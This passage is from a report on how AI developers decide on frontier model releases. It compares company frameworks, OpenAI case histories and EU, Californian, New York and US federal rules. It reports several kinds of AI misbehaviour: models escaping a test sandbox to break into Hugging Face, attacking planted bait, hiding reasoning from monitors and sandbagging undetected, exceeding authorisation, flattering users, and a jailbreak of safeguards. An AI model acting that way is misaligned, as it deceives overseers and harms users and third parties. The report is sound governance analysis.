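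The instruction applies only after a model has crossed a threshold, so a mistakenly low score would keep the report from reaching the leadership. It also binds "senior leadership" as a group, so one vice-president could read the report on behalf of the rest.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees its frontier models and reviews risk assessments. The members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Because G42 names these posts, it is possible to ask a particular person what they read, which can't be done when a developer refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

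### Meta and its automated reviews

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of July 2025 has research and product teams review the assessment of residual risk, joined by a multidisciplinary group "as needed". A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or halts the release. The framework doesn't identify the members of the leadership team, and no separate body oversees it.

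Meta reviews ordinary product changes through a separate process, which it has been automating. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments for updates to apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an immediate decision from an AI system, with requirements to meet before launch. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

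Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. A human reviewer who sees hundreds of trivial updates probably doesn't read each one carefully, so automating those could leave more time for the rest. But Meta has to sort the updates by risk before anyone has reviewed them. If it uses a questionnaire to do this, a human reviewer will see a dangerous change only if the product team recognised the danger and described it accurately.

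NPR's report shows that Meta is willing to make most of its launches without requiring a human reviewer to look at the evidence. The report was about product features, though, and doesn't show that Meta approves frontier models this way.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI's framework of August 2025 doesn't explain who makes the final decision. It ties deployment to benchmark scores and gives each risk an owner, who is responsible for reducing it. But it also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has found, without identifying who would do the weighing. The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in it. Elon Musk has reportedly explained that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, a remark that thezvi calls "rather bonkers crazy". If everyone is responsible for reading an evaluation, it's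 easy for nobody to do it.

The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers. Z.ai reported having 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety, in three teams. It also has a written policy of promptly informing the competent regulator if safety testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, but it hasn't published who approves a release. All three companies may have approval processes that they haven't published.

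### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The governance criteria include whether a company assigns an owner to each risk, has a risk committee, and sets rules for go/no-go decisions. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, along with their reasoning and the passages they relied on.

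The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Governance had the widest gap, with a median of 20 per cent against a possible 75. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, the rules on who signs off and what they must read should be among the easier things to fix.

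One criterion was whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether the approval process had worked as written. The researchers found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, which fits the wording of the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks.

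These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, so they don't describe the rules those two companies use now. Even updated scores wouldn't show how releases are approved in practice, because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present in the text, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A company with a high score for describing its risk officer's role might have an officer who approves releases from a slide deck, while a company with a score of zero might have an executive who reads all the evidence but isn't mentioned in the policy.

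Anthropic's practice has not always matched the text of its policy. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that a review of its first year under the policy found one round of evaluations had been finished three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Nobody could have discovered these lapses by scoring the policy, but anyone who read the internal Capability Report could have learned about the missing techniques, which were disclosed there.

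The table compares the developers' written rules, and "not stated" means that the framework is silent on the point.

| Developer and date of framework | Who prepares the evidence and advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the decider must see | Express duty on individuals to read the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff; Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | The group's recommendation | No; the duty to review falls on the advisory group |
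| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts; feedback from staff and some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is a major argument | Risk Report and feedback; not stated for releases between reports | Partly; both must review the Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Staff, with experts as needed | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Residual risk assessment; safety case at a critical level | Not stated |
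| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | Not stated | Capability documents and recommendation | Not stated; must judge whether the work was in good faith |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | Not stated | Safeguards plan and report, once a model crosses a threshold | On the leadership as a group |
| Meta, July 2025 | Research and product teams; review group as needed | "A leadership team" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
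| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| G42, February 2025 | Not stated | Frontier AI Governance Board | Not stated | Risk assessments | On the board as a group |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework as of late 2025 | – | – | – | – |

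## What do the known cases show about how evidence was used?

In the known cases, outsiders can often find out what a developer's staff knew before a release, but hardly ever what the person who approved it had read. Nearly all the detail concerns OpenAI. Former executives testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and OpenAI has published accounts of its own mistakes. Other evidence comes from people who spoke anonymously or repeated what colleagues had told them, and it deserves less weight.

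### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would need a review before its first release. They used the process for GPT-4 and other models.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine in India. Semafor found complaints about it on a Microsoft forum. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative seemed not to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. These posts, the best-documented part of the case, were a kind of incident record, but they went to a help desk.

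It is less clear whether the chatbot was running GPT-4 and whether the safety board had approved the test. In a New York Times report of June 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, so his account of that point is second-hand. He also said the board later learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

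A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. According to a letter to Sam Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, Microsoft later reversed its denial. Shaw also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. This appears to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's procedures dated from 2021, unless the board had changed its form or name in the meantime.

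OpenAI's directors apparently heard nothing from Altman about the Indian test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. In that account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, the directors were relying on the chief executive's word and would have found the error by checking the approvals. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian test among the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

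Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft of the risks of putting its unreleased model into the search engine. So Microsoft may have launched the Bing chatbot knowing about the problem, in which case reading more of the evidence wouldn't have helped.

### A model that nearly skipped the board

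Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another dispute about the Deployment Safety Board in a video deposition that the court saw in May 2026. She testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model didn't need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, though Peters doesn't name it.

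Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and one conversation was enough to find that his account and Altman's didn't match. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. If she is right, a model could have skipped its safety review because of a misreported legal opinion, and rules about what reviewers must read would not have prevented that.

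This is sworn testimony from one participant, Murati, who now runs a competing company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out that Musk, who also has a rival AI company, could benefit from hindering OpenAI. But Murati also criticised the directors for firing Altman, which is a reason not to dismiss her as hostile to him. Peters reports no answer from Altman to this allegation.

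Murati's reported testimony also doesn't cover what the board examined once it had the model. Toner told the court that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial.

### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then in its first version. The company's leaders set a launch date in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report the Sun Journal republished, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

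These sources were anonymous, but a representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed much of their account. The team had completed its evaluations in one week. The representative thought this was enough time but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. According to the report, the group received a "scorecard" of risks. A group given a scorecard and very little time will probably only read a summary, which is level two of the four levels of review, even if its members would prefer to do more.

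As a fallback, Murati and other OpenAI leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. This was a sensible way to keep the launch date without committing to an unsafe model, but it would work only if someone noticed the alarming result within the week.

The report doesn't identify who gave the final approval. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the report doesn't describe any severe harm that the tests missed.

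### The update that flattered its users

The fullest account of a release decision that went wrong comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

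A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an early assessment of the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

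Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, including the ones about behaviour.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide. None of the tests tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
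- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the deployment process, and the company had no measurement of sycophancy to give to whoever approved the update.

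OpenAI says it could have held back the update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched instead because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

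In the invented Heron example at the start of this report, the summary that reached the executive left out the important finding. In April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers did hear the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the automated tests and A/B results. The programmer Willison (2025) thought this was OpenAI's biggest mistake. A rule requiring the decision-maker to read every report might not have prevented it, because most of the reports were favourable.

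OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or what material they had, but reading the model's conversations directly might have helped. A remark like "slightly off" is easier to dismiss on a page of good scores than after reading twenty conversations in which the model praised whatever the user suggested. An executive needs no technical training to follow such conversations.

In OpenAI's defence, testers may feel slightly uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine, and a company that blocked a launch every time would release very little. The post doesn't give figures for how often testers had raised similar doubts before, so it's difficult to judge how strong this warning looked at the time.

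OpenAI then announced several changes to its approval process. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests looked good. It would also give spot checks more weight in the final decision, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

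These changes filled a gap. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track flattery as a danger, so the Safety Advisory Group probably had no reason to review the April update. Someone now had to approve the model's behaviour as well, but OpenAI didn't specify who, or whether they had to read the testers' comments themselves.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in affect later decisions?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face offers a way to check whether incident records influence what a company does next. It involved two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Fortune (2026), they used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet.

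OpenAI had an earlier warning, when one of its models posted its results on GitHub. That happened in mid-May or earlier, since Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed it at least ten weeks later. OpenAI took the model down, logged its misbehaviour, and returned it to internal use with better safeguards. Yet in July, as Constantin reported, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to have improved the safeguards on the first model without applying the lesson to its tests of other models.

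The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI had rated the models correctly. Outside experts told Fortune that the models might have reached Critical, the risk category for which OpenAI's own rules required a pause in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. One break-in doesn't establish the first ability, but it looks a good deal like evidence of the second. The August post doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed the incident in rating Sol.

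The incident had a clearer effect on how OpenAI prepared its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a new test that staff based on the incident. They took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation in which the break-in had occurred, and planted bait in the surrounding test infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the bait 55.4 per cent of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of attempts.

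This is good evidence that the incident record reached the people preparing the release, but weaker evidence that Astra was safe, because the test covers only two planted services in an unusual setting. OpenAI acknowledges these limits in the system card, but it expanded its discussion of them on 9 September, six days after the release. Whoever approved Astra may have known about the limits from other documents, but someone who relied on a draft of the public card might have trusted the result too much.

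### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying customers in the following days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

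OpenAI had detailed evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so staff built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI also had evidence that its safeguards had improved. When users tried to trick Astra into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

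OpenAI also knew of a weakness in one of Astra's safeguards, a system that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and disclosed it on release day in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. Informed people could disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so it would be useful to know who accepted it.

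Neither the post of 1 September nor the safety overview names that person or mentions the Safety Advisory Group. The post does conclude that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's test for recommending deployment, so somebody presumably applied that test. The public can see much of the evidence for this release but has no information about who read it.

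The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also tested Astra and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Mint doesn't date this finding, so its place in the sequence of events is unclear. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The two findings could both be correct, because they come from different tests, but someone deciding whether to release Astra with only OpenAI's results would have seen less reason for caution.

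### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users honestly about its work. In internal tests, the model had also used external tools when it was unsafe to do so.

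The model had improved in other ways. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But persistence can also lead a model to exceed what the user has authorised. A summary with a single overall score might have hidden this trade-off, so whoever stopped the release must have had more specific evidence.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and Mint both attribute the decision to shelve the model to OpenAI as a company. Jain explained the decision publicly, but neither account reports that Jain made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate would normally make such a decision. The board's safety committee, which can halt a release, may have made it instead, but neither account mentions the committee.

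The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the flattering update, which listed deception among the reasons to block a launch. But OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that month. The Senate was investigating it over the Hugging Face break-in, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped the launch without these other reasons for caution.

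### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. By early October he had resigned, and he explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks necessary. He blamed a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, he also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

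OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, to catch problems earlier in training. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which supports this claim.

Robinson's criticism carries weight because he handled the evidence for each major launch. In the passages Mint quotes, he complains about pace and attitude, but he doesn't claim that anyone approved a particular model without reading the evidence. An executive who is confident of fixing problems later could read a full report and still approve the release.

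### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Outsiders usually learn about a release decision because something went wrong or someone left the company unhappy. Nobody writes a post-mortem when a chief executive approves a model from a one-page note and nothing bad happens, and the public may never hear about an executive who reads the appendices, finds a problem and delays the launch by a week.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the failures alone. Suppose deciders read only a summary for 90 of 100 releases and all the reports for the other ten, and one release in ten goes wrong in each group. Nine of the ten failures would involve someone who had read only a summary, even though reading more made no difference. To find out whether reading more helps, researchers would also need to know what deciders read before the successful launches.

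The failures can still show how evidence gets lost or overruled. Murati's testimony concerns whether a model would go to its reviewers, and the 2024 launch of GPT-4o concerns how much time they would have. OpenAI's account of April 2025 shows that a company can know about a warning and still give it too little weight. A duty to read would help most when reviewers had the papers and enough time to read them, and none of these three cases clearly fits.

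The focus on OpenAI doesn't mean that Anthropic, Google or xAI handle evidence better. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified in the Musk trial, agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was superior to xAI's, according to TechCrunch, but she was judging xAI from outside. Anthropic has disclosed lapses of its own, such as late evaluations in its first year under its policy, but the disclosure covered whether it had followed its procedures, not what anyone had read before approving a release.

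A decision to carry on can be even harder to examine, because a company that keeps going has much less to explain than one that stops. In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That judgement may have been correct, but OpenAI had to explain why it was stopping and what would have to change before it resumed.

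## What do laws and governments require before a release?

The European Union and California both regulate how large developers handle the risks of frontier models, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of these rules requires the person who approves a release to read the risk assessment. Governments have also started to review models themselves. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off a model it had launched three days earlier, and OpenAI limited its next launch at the government's request, though neither company had a published standard to meet.

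### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These developers must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act covers these duties in a few lines, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) explains in much more detail how a developer can comply.

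Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the main risks, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Before the model goes on the market, staff identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities and users can get round safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

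The determination must "take into account at least the information gathered" in the earlier steps. This duty falls on the developer as a whole. If analysts consider the information and write a recommendation, the developer has arguably met it, even if the executive who approves the release reads only the recommendation. The Code doesn't specify who that executive is. Under the Code, a report counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the developer's own procedures require, which for OpenAI are those in Appendix B.

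The developer must use a Safety and Security Model Report to justify in detail why it accepts the risks, identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision. OpenAI's promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable closely follows this part of the Code. The Model Report must also include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

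The random samples are a good idea because they put some of the raw evidence in the same document as the conclusions, but five samples can easily miss a rare failure. Heron, the invented model, escaped to the internet in six of its 400 attempts, so five random transcripts would have about a 7 per cent chance of including an escape. The developer must also add any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but Heron's testers wouldn't have known to include the escapes because they had attributed them to connection errors.

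Developers send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They normally provide it by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the justification. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the developer doesn't need its approval to release the model. The public could therefore have a model before any European official has the full test results.

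The Code is stricter about incidents than the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, neither of which requires anyone to read an incident record. It requires developers to use information about serious incidents when they estimate a risk, and to consider near misses, including those involving similar models, when they list the risks a model might pose. An OpenAI model's posting of its own test results on GitHub would probably count as a near miss, so the company should have considered it when assessing later models.

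The Code also covers who is responsible for what. A developer can satisfy this part by dividing the work as follows:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- An executive who runs neither research nor products monitors the process and is responsible for the risk assessments.
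- Internal auditors, or people in a similar role, check the process and report to the board.

Under this arrangement, the head of a product can own the risk of launching it but can't be in charge of assessing that risk. This separation is sensible, but it means the risk owner will usually learn about the evidence from someone else. The company must give everyone in these roles appropriate resources, including "access to information and knowledge". Like the powers of OpenAI's board committee, this lets people see the evidence but doesn't require them to look at it.

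Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

The AI Act binds all of them. Its duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

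The Commission can now enforce the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not every procedure in the Code. It would struggle to fine a company merely because the chief executive had not read the appendices. But if the appendices contained a warning that nobody had followed up, the Commission could argue that the company hadn't properly assessed the risk.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act lists the subjects that the framework has to cover, and two of them concern release approval. The developer must describe how it approaches:

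- "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a frontier model or to use it extensively inside the company
- "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"

The Act's wording on reviewing assessments is promising because it makes the review part of the decision, refers to the assessments themselves rather than a recommendation based on them, and covers extensive internal use as well as release. But it doesn't specify who does the reviewing. Each developer specifies that itself and then has to do what it wrote. OpenAI can write that its advisory group reviews the reports and the chief executive decides on the group's recommendation. A developer could probably also comply by writing that its chief executive reads a two-page summary, and then providing that summary.

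If a developer breaks its published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company committed in its framework to having the chief executive read every evaluation report in full, and he didn't, the state would have a case.

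This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because it would be much easier to prove that a named executive hadn't read a report than that an "appropriate governance function", Google DeepMind's term for its decision-maker, hadn't considered one.

The case for leaving so much to the developers is that they have most of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. California is just starting and still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. If it expected each framework to identify who reviews the assessments and which documents they receive, an outsider could at least tell whether those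 reviewers could rely on a summary alone.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a company may have to assess a danger under California law that its own framework would not treat as severe.

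### New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's version is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Legislators had originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this ban with California's approach, in which the developer publishes a framework and follows it. Like California's law, the amended Act requires the framework to cover how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model, but doesn't specify who must read them. Reading a summary would therefore be enough if the developer's framework allowed it.

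The ban in the original bill would have given executives a stronger reason to read the evidence. A company could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had followed its own procedure, so whoever approved the release would have wanted to know what the tests had found. Under the amended Act, following the procedure is most of what a company has to do. But the ban's standard, "unreasonable risk", is hard to define for a technology this new, and a developer might have learned what it meant only after losing in court.

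### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement. It is one page long, and Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, and accept outside audits and board oversight.

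On 3 December, US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord.

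The auditors could be useful because, with enough access, they could find out what an executive had received before approving a release. The board committees will have a narrower job, and could review compliance with the Accord by confirming that the team and the auditor exist, without looking at any model's test results.

### The executive order on model reviews

American officials were testing unreleased models well before the Accord. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had worked with them on this testing for nearly two years. That May, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release. Officials were not blocking releases then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

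Trump put the reviews on a more formal footing on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
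3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

None of these steps is an approval, and this part of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It also has no criteria for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the NSA's threshold measures how dangerous a model's abilities are, not whether its safeguards are good enough. The order doesn't name anyone to make that judgement, so it doesn't specify what they should read.

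The legal blog Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system this way even if he had wanted to, because he would have needed an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. Within weeks, though, the government was deciding who could use two new models.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to The Information, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout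 now requires US government approval*, officials didn't object when Anthropic told them about the planned release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department issued the directive under its export control powers, which the government normally uses to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known time the US had used these powers in this way.

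The directive didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

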